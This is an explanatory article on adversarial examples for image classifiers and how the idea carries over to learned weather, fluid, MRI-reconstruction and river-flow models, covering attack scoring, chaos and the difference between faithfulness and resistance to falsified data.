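# Adversarial Robustness in Image Classifiers and in Physical Forecasting Models: Which Lessons Carry Over

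## Learned forecast models and adversarial examples in image recognition

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. In the textbook case, someone changes the pixel values in a photograph of a cat by amounts too small to notice, and an image classifier that used to recognise the cat may label it a toaster. The new label is clearly wrong because the picture still shows a cat.

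Neural networks now forecast the weather too, and it is easy to test them as image classifiers are tested, by slightly changing the input temperatures and winds and measuring how much the forecast changes. The result is harder to interpret. A small change in the atmosphere leads to different weather within a week or two, both in reality and in any good simulation, so a forecast may be correct even if it changes a lot after a small change in the input.

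A weather model can be "robust" in two senses. It is faithful if it responds to a changed input as the real atmosphere would, and tamper-resistant if its forecast stays close to the actual weather even when someone has falsified the input data. A perfect simulation of the atmosphere would be completely faithful but could still fail badly on tamper resistance, because it would correctly compute how the weather would develop from the false data.

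### How a learned model makes a forecast

A physics-based weather model, or solver, computes the future state of the atmosphere by solving the governing equations numerically, in time steps of seconds or minutes. A learned forecast model is a neural network, trained on past states, that predicts several hours ahead in a single step. Its input is a grid of points around the globe, with values at each point for temperature, wind, pressure, humidity and other variables at many heights. *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) compares global models, most of which use a grid spacing of 0.25 degrees, or about a million points. With dozens of values at each point, one state contains tens of millions of numbers, compared with about 150,000 in a typical input to an image classifier.

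The network $f$ takes the present state $x_t$ (and, in some models, the state before it) and estimates the next one, $\hat{x}_{t+1} = f(x_t)$. The step is six hours in GraphCast and twelve in GenCast, two models from Google DeepMind. To look further ahead, the forecaster repeatedly feeds the output back in as the new input, so that $\hat{x}_{t+2} = f(f(x_t))$. This procedure is called autoregressive rollout. A ten-day forecast with a six-hour step takes forty passes through the same network, and an error in an early pass affects all the later ones. For forecasts up to six weeks ahead, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) lengthened the step of its experimental model to 24 hours, partly to limit this accumulation of errors (Snell, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*).

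Training needs a long record of past states, and for most models that record is ERA5, an ECMWF reanalysis: a reconstruction of decades of past weather, made by running one modern system over all the old observations. (Its successor ERA6 is in production, and ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) gives the end of 2027 for the first data.) The network receives one state from the record and predicts the next, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to shrink the mean squared error,

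$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\big(\hat{x}_{t+1,i} - x_{t+1,i}\big)^2,$$

where $i$ runs over all grid points and variables and the weights $w_i$ set how much each one counts. Many models then get further training on rollouts of several steps.

When several outcomes are possible, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is their average. If a storm may pass either north or south of a city, the best-scoring forecast is a weak storm smeared across both tracks. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, give this as the reason the first generation of learned models produced overly smooth fields.

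More importantly for robustness, the training objective contains no equation of motion and never compares two nearly identical inputs. The weather record contains no such pairs, because each day happened only once. A network may still learn how to respond to small changes by generalising from ordinary weather, and the forecasts are good enough to suggest that it learns a fair amount, but the objective doesn't test this directly. Google's NeuralGCM is a partial exception because it keeps a conventional solver for the large-scale flow and uses a network only for clouds, radiation and other processes too small for the grid.

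### Ensembles

Forecasters usually want a range of possible outcomes, so they run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting state or in the model itself. GenCast produces this range with diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. As Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) describe in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, GenCast starts each step from random noise. A network then removes the noise in stages, guided by the two most recent weather states, until a plausible next state remains. Each draw of noise produces a different member of the ensemble. Because each member is a sample rather than an average, it keeps much more fine detail. The randomness also makes harmful perturbations harder to construct, since the attacker cannot know which noise the forecaster will draw.

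ECMWF's ensemble model, AIFS ENS, injects noise inside the network and requires only one evaluation per forecast step, whereas a diffusion model requires many. Its training minimises the continuous ranked probability score, which penalises an ensemble both for being far from the outcome and for having the wrong spread.

### Where the starting state comes from

The starting state of a forecast, called the *analysis*, is an estimate, because no instrument measures the atmosphere at a million evenly spaced points. Data assimilation produces this estimate. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) outlines how the centre combines observations from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources with the background, a short forecast from the previous analysis. The procedure searches for the state that fits both, giving each less weight the larger its expected error.

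For example, suppose the background temperature is 10 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a satellite reading implies 13 °C with a typical error of 2 °C. Weighting each by the inverse of its squared error gives the reading one fifth of the total weight, so the analysis is 10.6 °C. Falsifying the reading by 3 °C would therefore move the analysis by only 0.6 °C, and other nearby observations would reduce that shift further. Satellites are still the obvious target because they supply nearly 90% of the assimilated data, according to a figure Imgrund and colleagues cite.

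ECMWF's operational learned models start from the analysis produced by its physics-based system, the IFS, and are sensitive to how that analysis is made. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that when ECMWF prepared an IFS upgrade, the new analyses raised the two-metre temperature errors of the first AIFS version by up to 20%. The errors rose without any attack, because the new analyses differed statistically from the data the network had trained on. Further training on the new analyses removed the increase almost everywhere, though a small one remained in the Arctic. ECMWF is also running a prototype that skips the analysis and forecasts directly from the last 30 hours of observations, which would remove one filter between a falsified measurement and the forecast.

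### Who runs these models in 2026

Public forecasts already depend on learned forecast models. ECMWF put its single-forecast model into operation on 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). On 1 July it added the ensemble, which runs 51 forecasts alongside the IFS (ECMWF, 2025). Version 2 of both went live on 12 May 2026.

In the United States, the first version of NOAA's Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) dates from December 2025 and builds on GraphCast, according to NOAA's *Change Log*. NOAA also runs a learned ensemble and a hybrid one. The AIGFS upgrade of 27 July 2026 replaced the squared error at grid points with a loss computed on spherical harmonics, wave patterns that add up to a field on a globe. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade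 (v1.1)* (2026) says that this and other changes reduced blurring at long range. Germany's weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst, launched its own model, AICON, on 2 March 2026. It trained AICON on 15 years of its own analyses at 13 km resolution and keeps the physics-based ICON as the core of its system, according to its *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026).

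### Chaos and error growth

In a chaotic system, two nearly equal states diverge roughly exponentially until they are no more alike than two states picked at random. Meteorologists often express the rate as a doubling time $T$, so a difference of size $e_0$ grows to $e_0\,2^{t/T}$ after time $t$. Selz and Craig give a doubling time of about one day for uncertainties as large as those in today's analyses. They measure the variance of the wind, which is a squared quantity, so the wind difference itself takes about two days to double.

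Suppose that two atmospheres differ by 0.5 metres per second in a typical high-altitude wind, and that this difference doubles every two days. After eight days it reaches 8 m/s. The growth levels off somewhere beyond that, because there is a limit to how much two weather maps can differ. At this doubling rate, each halving of the initial error would add two days of useful forecast, without limit.

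Very small errors grow much faster than moderate ones. Selz and Craig ran the weather model ICON on a 2.5 km grid, fine enough to represent thunderstorms, and started it from states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. The variance of the wind grew by about five orders of magnitude in twelve hours, mostly where there was rain and convection. The differences then spread to larger scales, and their growth slowed to the familiar doubling each day. Each further cut in the initial error therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, which is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. In theory, the limit for even the largest weather patterns is about two weeks.

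The limit on predictability also bounds what an attacker can add. At a range of two weeks or more, any disturbance will change the weather, so an attacker gains little by choosing it carefully. At three or five days, a random disturbance of the same size has had much less effect, and the choice of direction matters a great deal.

For decades, meteorologists have deliberately chosen small changes to a forecast's starting state that grow quickly. The Jacobian of the forecast, $M$, is the matrix of first derivatives of the later state with respect to the initial one. A small change $\delta$ at the start becomes roughly $M\delta$ at the end, and the leading singular vector of $M$ is the change that grows most for its size. ECMWF adds such vectors to the starting states of its physics-based ensemble to give it a realistic spread.

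### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples for deep image classifiers in 2013. The definition that became standard has a classifier $f$, a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, and a loss $\ell$ that is large when the output disagrees with the label. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon .$$

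The perturbation $\delta$ must stay inside a ball whose radius $\epsilon$ is called the budget. The usual choice is the maximum norm, under which no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Under the Euclidean norm, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ball approximates the set of changes that would not alter the label a person gives the picture, so $y$ stays fixed while $x$ changes. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong output and minimises the distance between it and the model's output.

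A network is differentiable, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, takes one step:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the image, this would produce the largest possible increase, equal to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Each derivative is tiny, but there are about 150,000 of them, so the sum can be large. In a famous example from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a classifier correctly labelled an image as a panda, then labelled the altered image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

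A real model's loss is curved, so one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the standard test in 2017, takes many short steps. It recomputes the gradient after each step and moves the perturbation back to the nearest point in the ball whenever it leaves. Attackers often repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the worst result. PGD finds strong perturbations in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to find the worst one, so a failed search doesn't prove that a model is safe.

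Work with these tools produced four findings that people now often quote as facts about neural networks in general. In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues argued that robustness can reduce accuracy, since classifiers trained to withstand perturbations did worse on ordinary images. In the same year Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that several defences relied on gradient masking, which made their gradients useless to the attack but did not remove the adversarial examples. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label but whose effect a small perturbation can reverse. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence.

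### What is different about weather

All of that evidence comes from models that choose among labels. A label flips at a boundary, so an attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails. A forecast error can be any size, whether 0.3 degrees or 8, so anyone who reports a successful attack on a forecast model has to say how large an error counts as success. Imgrund and colleagues, who attacked GenCast, define success in terms of extreme events. In one of their illustrations, the attacker tries to raise the minimum wind speed in a box around London so that the forecast shows a gale over the whole area.

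The fixed $y$ in the definition doesn't suit a chaotic system, because the correct forecast changes with the input. A small enough $\delta$ doesn't change the correct label of a cat picture, but the correct forecast for $x+\delta$ is the weather that would follow from $x+\delta$, which differs from the weather that follows from $x$ by an amount that grows with lead time. ECMWF's singular vectors would count as successful attacks on its own physics-based model if one scored the perturbed forecasts against the original outcome.

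The inputs to a forecast model must also satisfy physical constraints. Any set of pixel values in the permitted range forms an image, whereas humidity cannot be negative, and on large scales outside the tropics the wind and pressure fields stay close to a balance between the pressure force and the effect of the Earth's rotation. A perturbation that treats every grid value as a free number will usually break that balance. An attacker who falsifies observations must also get past forecasting centres' routine checks, which compare incoming measurements with the background and look for anomalies. *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English, Bormann and colleagues, 2026) describes these checks. Imgrund and colleagues represent these limits by requiring that the perturbation of each variable average to zero and have a standard deviation of at most $\epsilon$. They apply the perturbation directly to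 the gridded state, after assimilation, so their optimisation does not test whether a set of false satellite readings could produce it.

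## What counts as an error when the correct output changes with the input

Anyone can see that a stop sign with slightly altered pixels is still a stop sign, so the original label can remain the correct answer in an attack on an image classifier. Nobody can check by looking whether the correct output for a physical system has changed. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026), which attacks models that predict river flow from daily weather, gives the example of a little extra rain. On very dry ground, it may produce no runoff until the soil reaches a threshold, after which the river rises abruptly, while on saturated ground it may run straight into the river. The flow a gauge recorded is the correct answer for the rain that fell, but it may be wrong for an altered rainfall record.

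Earlier attacks on regression and time-series models usually ignored this problem. According to *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2026), the people who designed those attacks knew that the true output should change with the input but had no way to compute the new one, so they kept the old output and assumed the difference was too small to matter. When a network imitates a solver, the attacker can compute the new output by running the solver again on the altered input.

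### Three ways to score a perturbed forecast

Sun works with neural operators, which are networks that take a whole field as input (the velocity of a fluid at every point, say) and return another whole field. They learn to reproduce a solver's output at much lower cost. If $F$ is the network, $G$ the solver, $x$ the original input and $\delta$ the perturbation, an attacker can try to maximise any of three distances:

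$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \|F(x+\delta) - G(x)\|$$

$$\mathcal{L}_3 = \|F(x+\delta) - G(x+\delta)\|$$

$\mathcal{L}_1$ is the distance from the network's output on the original input, so it needs no correct output. $\mathcal{L}_2$ uses a fixed reference, the correct output for the original input, as attacks on classifiers do. $\mathcal{L}_3$ uses a moving reference, which the solver recomputes for every perturbation the attacker tries.

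If the network is a perfect emulator, meaning that $F$ and $G$ agree on every input within the budget, then $\mathcal{L}_3$ is zero for every allowed perturbation. $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ both equal $\|G(x+\delta)-G(x)\|$, which is how much the physics itself responds to the perturbation. A perfect emulator of a chaotic system can therefore look extremely fragile on these two distances. A network that ignores its input and always returns $G(x)$ would score zero on both. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* makes the same point with a model that always predicts an empty river, so no attack can change its output.

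A system with one variable illustrates this. Let $x$ be how far the wind at one place is above its average, in metres per second, and suppose the physics multiplies $x$ by 4 over the forecast period. (Wind differences that double every two days, roughly the rate that Selz and Craig report, would quadruple in four days.) Today's value is 2 m/s, so the correct forecast is 8 m/s. An attacker who may change the input by up to 0.5 m/s raises it to 2.5 m/s, for which the physics gives 10 m/s.

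Four models can all be exactly right for the original input and differ only in slope, the change in the forecast per unit change in the input.

| Slope of the model | Forecast for 2.5 m/s | Distance from the fixed reference (8 m/s) | Distance from the moving reference (10 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The model with slope 4 matches the physics exactly. It ranks third of the four under the fixed reference, which puts the model that ignores its input first. The moving reference puts that model last. All four models are exactly right on the original input, so $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ give the same numbers here, and ordinary accuracy tests on that input couldn't distinguish the models.

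### Why a small Jacobian is the wrong goal

Research on classifiers often treats low sensitivity as desirable, and some work on neural operators has adopted this view. Sun cites StablePDENet, a training method whose paper uses the largest singular value of the network's Jacobian, $J_F$, to measure stability. This value is the greatest factor by which the network can amplify a very small input change. By this measure, the model with slope 1 is four times as stable as the correct one.

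A faithful network has to amplify what the physics amplifies, so its Jacobian should match the solver's, $J_G$, however large that is. The quantity that should be small is the Jacobian of the error. If $e(x) = F(x) - G(x)$, then

$$J_e = J_F - J_G .$$

In the example $J_e$ is $1-4=-3$ for the sluggish model, $6-4=2$ for the oversensitive one and 0 for the correct one.

A small perturbation $h$ changes the error from $e$ to about $e + J_e h$. Half the squared error therefore changes by about

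$$e^{\top} J_e h = (J_e^{\top} e)\cdot h ,$$

and it grows fastest when $h$ points along $J_e^{\top}e$. With a small budget $\epsilon$ in the Euclidean norm, the worst possible increase is about $\epsilon\,\|J_e^{\top}e\|$. Sun proposes this length as a cheap measure of robustness, since it takes a single multiplication by the transposed Jacobian, whereas finding the largest singular value takes many. In Sun's experiments it also followed the damage done by real attacks more closely than the singular value did.

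$J_e^{\top}e$ is a flawed measure of faithfulness, though, because it multiplies the Jacobian by the current error and so vanishes wherever the network is exactly right. All four models in the table would get a perfect score at $x=2$, including the one that ignores its input, because the damage there grows with the square of the perturbation and the formula keeps only the linear term. $J_e^{\top}e$ is a good guide to what a small attack will do to a particular forecast, but checking whether a network has learned the right response requires looking at $J_e$ itself or applying finite perturbations.

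### What the three attacks find in practice

Sun ran the three attacks against networks trained on standard benchmark problems. Burgers' equation describes a fluid moving along a line, where faster parts catch up with slower ones and form steep fronts. The network takes the initial velocity at 1,024 points and returns the velocity one time unit later. The Darcy problem does not involve time. Its input is a map of a porous material in which each point has either low or high permeability, and its output is the resulting steady pressure. Here the attacker switches up to $K$ points to the other value, so the attacked map is always valid. For the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a swirling fluid in two dimensions, the network receives ten successive frames and predicts the next ten, and Sun scores the last one.

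Each attack took 100 steps on Burgers and Darcy and 50 on Navier–Stokes. Sun then scored every attack by running the solver on the perturbed input and measuring how far the network's output was from the solver's. The table gives averages at the smallest and largest budgets, over 50 inputs for Burgers and 20 each for Darcy and Navier–Stokes. Units differ between the three systems, so only numbers within a row are comparable.

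| System and budget | Attack on distance from own clean output | Attack with fixed reference | Attack with moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| Burgers, 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Darcy, 100 flips | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| Darcy, 875 flips | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 | 65 | 60 | 127 |
| Navier–Stokes, 64 | 191 | 89 | 325 |

The moving-reference attack predictably does best, since it maximises the quantity used to compare the attacks, but the other attacks find surprisingly little error. On Burgers, the true error of their perturbed forecasts stayed at about 0.1 after an eightfold increase in the budget, while the moving-reference attack raised it above 0.7. The moving-reference attack did best on all 50 Burgers inputs at every budget, and on Darcy it did best on 14 of 20 inputs at the smallest budget and all 20 at the largest.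 In one Navier–Stokes case that Sun shows in detail, it raised the error from 35 to 264.

The reason may be that, to first order, an attack on the distance from the network's own output looks for the $\delta$ that makes $J_F\delta$ large, which is the direction the network amplifies most. A reasonably good emulator will have learned that direction from the solver, so both outputs move a long way together and the gap between them hardly changes. The attack therefore tests the network where it imitates the physics best. Sun's analysis of the Jacobians supports this explanation, since the network and solver can share their dominant directions of response while the difference between them is largest in other directions, often with finer ripples. The perturbations from the moving-reference attack on Burgers and Navier–Stokes were also visibly more rippled.

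A fixed-reference test can therefore count a correct response as an error, and it may miss inputs on which the network departs from the physics.

Sun also tried an attack on Darcy that searches for inputs where the network's output violates the governing equation as much as possible. This takes less compute because it never runs the solver during the search. The true error stayed at about 0.0245 for every budget, lower than with any of the other attacks. A field can nearly satisfy an equation and still be some distance from the solution, so the size of the violation is a weak indicator of the size of the error.

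Because the correct output changes with the input, the full attack needs both the solver's output and its derivative $J_G$ at every attack step. The gradient of half the squared error is $(J_F - J_G)^{\top}e$. The Navier–Stokes solver takes 4,000 internal steps per run, and computing the derivative means storing or recomputing all of them. Estimating it by changing one input value at a time would take 131,072 runs per attack step on a 256 by 256 grid. An attacker who has only the solver's output can leave out $J_G$. That usually gave a weaker attack, although at the largest Navier–Stokes budget one variant with only part of the gradient did slightly better than the full attack.

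There is another difficulty in carrying the method over to weather. Sun's solver defines the truth, since it produced the training data. A learned weather model trains on a reconstruction of what actually happened, and may forecast better than the solver that someone would use to check it. $\mathcal{L}_3$ would then count the solver's own forecast errors against the network. Comparing the two *changes*,

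$$\big[F(x+\delta)-F(x)\big] - \big[G(x+\delta)-G(x)\big],$$

removes any error that is the same before and after the perturbation. This is how much $e$ changes, so for small perturbations it is approximately $J_e\delta$. It still relies on the solver to respond correctly, which is a weaker assumption than a perfect forecast but not a trivial one.

### When the observations are false

So far, the perturbed input has represented a state the atmosphere could really be in, and the test has measured the model's faithfulness. If someone falsifies satellite readings, however, the forecasting centre starts from $x+\delta$ while the real atmosphere evolves from $x$. The correct output is still the weather that develops from $x$, so $\mathcal{L}_2$ is the right measure of tamper resistance.

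In the one-variable example, the real wind is 2 m/s above average and the falsified analysis puts it at 2.5. Four days later the real value is 8 m/s. The perfect emulator forecasts 10 and is wrong by 2, while the model that ignores its input is exactly right. Imgrund and colleagues' attack on GenCast is an example of this case, because their attacker falsifies observations without changing the actual weather.

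The two questions are connected by an identity:

$$F(x+\delta)-G(x) = \big[F(x+\delta)-G(x+\delta)\big] + \big[G(x+\delta)-G(x)\big].$$

The left side is the error of a forecast made from false data. The first bracket is the network's error in following the physics, and the second is the change that the false data causes in the outcome under the physics. For a photograph the second bracket is zero, so fixed and moving references give the same score, and researchers working on classifiers never had to distinguish them. For a forecast the second bracket grows with lead time and may come to dominate the total error. Making the network more faithful to the physics will not reduce it.

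A model that receives only the analysis also can't be both fully faithful and fully tamper-resistant. Suppose it receives 2.5 m/s. If this is the true state, the right answer is 10, but if someone has raised it from 2, the right answer is 8. Whatever number the model returns, its errors in the two cases add up to at least 2. In general, they add up to at least $\|G(x+\delta)-G(x)\|$, by the triangle inequality. To do better, the model needs evidence about which case is real, such as a neighbouring weather station that disagrees. Data assimilation has this kind of evidence, which is why a reading falsified by 3 °C moved the analysis by only 0.6 °C in the earlier example. A network that starts from the finished analysis doesn't have it, unless the false state looks unlike any real one.

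The distinction affects how to read reports of large failures. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, attacked four neural operators that predict pressure and velocity at 3,977 points inside a heat exchanger of a kind relevant to nuclear reactors. The 102 inputs are the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall. The attack repeatedly selects and combines the most damaging perturbations from a population of candidates, so it needs no gradients. Relative errors rose from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the network. By altering three inputs, the attack pushed the most vulnerable network's error above 30% in 94.5% of cases. Random changes of the same size almost never succeeded.

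Roy and colleagues consider an intruder who corrupts sensor readings on their way to the model. In that scenario, a prediction far from the true flow is dangerous whatever causes it. But they also attribute the failures to a mismatch in what the networks have learned, and testing that claim requires running the solver on the same altered inputs. The solver's output could also change substantially. The attacks varied the inlet speed between 4.25 and 4.77 m/s, and if the pressure drop is roughly proportional to the square of the speed, as it is in turbulent flow, it rises by about a quarter across this range. A change in heat flux at a single point on the wall should affect the real flow much less, so an attack that works through one such point is better evidence against the network.

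A fixed-reference error therefore needs to be compared with something, most naturally the error caused by an equally strong attack designed specifically for a physics-based method. Researchers in medical image reconstruction argued about this same comparison.

### The dispute over image reconstruction

A magnetic resonance scanner measures an image as a set of wave components, and a shorter scan collects fewer of them than the image has pixels. The scanner records $y = Ax$, where $x$ is the image and the matrix $A$ has fewer rows than columns. Many images fit the same measurements, so the reconstruction method has to choose among them. Classical methods choose by a rule, such as total-variation minimisation, which selects the image with the least total change between neighbouring pixels. A neural network instead learns from examples what images usually look like.

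Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six such networks and concluded that deep learning typically gives unstable methods. They searched for a small change $r$ to the image that would make $\|f(y+Ar)-f(y)\|$ large, where $f$ is the network. This is Sun's $\mathcal{L}_1$, which measures distance from the network's own output on the clean input. Changes that were almost invisible in the original image produced severe artefacts in the reconstruction. In one case, a small heart shape added to a brain scan as a test detail gradually vanished. Classical methods produced good images from the same perturbed inputs, which they took as proof that the fault was in the networks and not in the problem.

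But the perturbations had been designed to harm the networks, and an equally small perturbation designed to harm the classical method might do just as much damage. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) tested this in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*. They attacked more than 25 networks and the classical method, total-variation minimisation, each time searching for the measurement noise that would move the reconstruction as far as possible from the true image. A fixed reference is appropriate here because noise in the scanner doesn't change the patient. The classical method was harder to attack because it has no formula to differentiate, only an optimisation that runs until it converges, so they wrote out its iterations as a chain of steps and computed the gradient through the chain.

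The classical method was about as vulnerable as the networks, and sometimes more so. On simulated scans of ellipses with 8% adversarial noise, its relative error was 20.7%, against 20.4% for a standard network and 19.0% for the best one. With random noise of the same size, the errors were only 5.5%, 3.7% and 2.5%, so adversarial noise was much more damaging to all three methods. On real knee scans with 2.5% adversarial noise, the classical method's error was 13.0%, against 9.8% and 9.2% for the two networks. The classical method was slightly more accurate than the best network on the ellipses when the adversarial noise was only 0.5%.

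Genzel and colleagues also tested methods on noise built against other methods. The noise built against the best network put real traces of ellipses into the measurements. Both the network and the classical method correctly reconstructed these ellipses from the data, although they weren't in the true image and looked like a typical network hallucination. Noise built against the classical method had little effect on the networks, so testing the transfer in only one direction can make either the networks or the classical method look stable.

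This doesn't entirely settle the dispute in the networks' favour. The two groups tested different networks, and Genzel and colleagues say they aren't claiming that every learned method is stable. They also found one cause of instability. A network trained on noise-free measurements broke down at about 15% adversarial noise, but the same network trained with random noise did not. They suggest that this may account for the earlier failures. It can't be the whole explanation, because Antun and colleagues report that one of their unstable networks, AUTOMAP, had noise in its training data.

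*The troublesome kernel* (2020), by Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, considers two clearly different images whose measurements are nearly identical. Suppose the images are a distance $d$ apart, their measurements differ by at most $\eta$, and a method recovers each image to within $\eta$. Switching from one image's measurements to the other's then changes the input by at most $\eta$ but the output by at least $d-2\eta$. If $d$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.01, the method amplifies the change at least 98 times. Any method, whether or not it uses a neural network, must therefore either be unstable or miss some of the details that barely affect the measurements.

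The limit depends on the measurements. When Genzel and colleagues switched to a scanning pattern that left out whole lines of data, the classical method and a network both became easier to attack and showed similar line-shaped artefacts. A later overview, *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (2024), applied projected gradient descent to classical and learned reconstructions of a toy problem, and found that a reconstruction with weak regularisation (the preference for plausible images) was very susceptible.

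Antun and colleagues also tested faithfulness, though they didn't call it that. They added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images and checked whether these appeared in the reconstructions. The additions change the image itself, so the output should change too. The network Deep MRI reproduced these details very well but was highly unstable to tiny perturbations, and they report that networks that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. This is roughly what one would expect if a method has to respond to small signals and ignore small perturbations but cannot tell them apart.

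Adding a classifier after the reconstruction step brings back the vulnerability to attack seen in ordinary image classifiers. Genzel and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits in reconstructed images. Beyond some noise level, the attack reduced the network's accuracy to zero, whether the reconstruction method was classical or learned, although a person could still recognise the digits. Smooth errors in the images had pushed the classifier across a boundary between labels. A forecast of a continuous quantity has no such boundary unless someone adds one, for example by issuing a warning above a certain wind speed.

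### Attacking two models of the same river

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* makes a similar comparison for river forecasting, using two models in 1,347 German catchments. HBV, a conventional model, treats a catchment as five connected stores of water, such as snow, soil and groundwater, and tracks the flows between them. The other model is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence day by day and retains information from earlier days. Both take daily precipitation, temperature and potential evaporation as inputs, and both are differentiable, so the fast gradient sign method works on either.

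The attack could shift each daily value by 0.2 mm of rain or 0.2 °C. That is well within the uncertainty of the data, since the rainfall product differs from gauge readings by 1 to 2 mm a day on average. The score is the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which compares a predicted series of flows with the observed one and equals 1 for a perfect match. The LSTM's median fell from 0.833 to 0.728 and HBV's from 0.681 to 0.517. The LSTM lost less and still scored higher under attack than HBV did without one. Its higher starting score doesn't fully explain the smaller loss, because among catchments where each model began with a score between 0.8 and 0.9, the median loss was 0.075 for the LSTM and 0.117 for HBV. An iterative attack, tried on several catchments, did little more damage than the single step.

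These scores use the flow that the gauges recorded, so they measure resistance to tampering, and by that standard the LSTM is clearly better. They don't measure which model responds more like a real river. HBV has to send any added water somewhere, and part of its larger response may be what the catchment would do. Both models were most easily disturbed in dry catchments, with rank correlations between aridity and the rise in squared error of 0.76 for HBV and 0.69 for the LSTM. This pattern in two such different models suggests that some of the sensitivity comes from the hydrology. The paper leaves open whether the present level of robustness is a strength or a flaw, because too little is known about how real catchments respond.

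When no trusted solver can compute the correct output for a changed input, physical reasoning can sometimes still constrain it. Nobody knows precisely how much a river should rise after extra rain, but it shouldn't fall. *HydroTuring* (2026), a set of physical tests for hydrological models, applies this idea to a publicly released LSTM from a line of flood-forecasting models. The network passed 5 of the 11 tests that could be run on it. When the testers added 120 mm of rain, its runoff later dropped 0.18 mm a day below that of an otherwise identical run without the added rain. The test used artificial weather and treated the network as a model of an average catchment, so the size of the drop can't tell us much about any particular river, but a drop is wrong for every river. If an attack were scored against recorded flows, this drop would appear as only a small change and might even improve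 the network's score.

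## Which input changes are allowed: pixel limits and physical limits

An attack searches only the perturbations its limit allows, so the measured damage means little unless we know what those perturbations are. For photographs, the norm limit is a proxy for whether a person would notice the change, as Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting Fails*. The proxy is crude because moving a picture one pixel to the left changes thousands of values without anyone noticing, while a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8.

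A change to a weather state can matter even if a forecaster would overlook it. One extra degree along a front, for example, might matter a great deal three days later. The nearest equivalent to a limit based on human perception is the uncertainty of the analysis. A change no larger than the typical analysis error produces another state that fits the observations about as well. The true atmosphere could be in that state, so a faithful model should respond to it correctly. A forecasting centre would also struggle to notice that someone had made the change.

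### Standard deviations of what?

Temperature, wind and pressure have different units, so attackers usually divide each variable by a standard deviation before they apply a limit. This can be the standard deviation of the variable itself or of the error in its analysis. For air temperature two metres above the ground, *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) gives a standard deviation of 21 K in a coarse version of ERA5. Most of that comes from the contrast between tropics and poles and between summer and winter. The typical error of an analysis is closer to 1 K. A limit of 0.1 standard deviations therefore means 2.1 K under the first convention and about 0.1 K under the second.

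Imgrund and colleagues scale the limit on each variable to the typical error of the background, which is the better choice for a starting state. Meteorologists who compute singular vectors often use energy as the common unit for different variables. With a reference temperature of 300 K, a 1 K change then counts as much as a wind change of about 1.8 m/s.

Even a small change to an input can be physically impossible. Very cold air holds about 0.5 g/kg of water vapour, so subtracting 0.6 g/kg, which would be a small change in tropical air, leaves a negative amount of water.

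### Errors that belong together

Scaling each variable separately still treats the variables as independent, and in the atmosphere they aren't. The large-scale balance between wind and pressure has the approximate form

$$f v = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}, \qquad f u = -\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial y},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the eastward and northward wind, $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation (about $10^{-4}$ per second in middle latitudes), and $\Phi$ is the geopotential, roughly the height of a pressure surface times gravity. A wind change of 1 m/s across 1,000 km goes with a change of 100 m²/s² in the geopotential difference, or about 10 metres of height.

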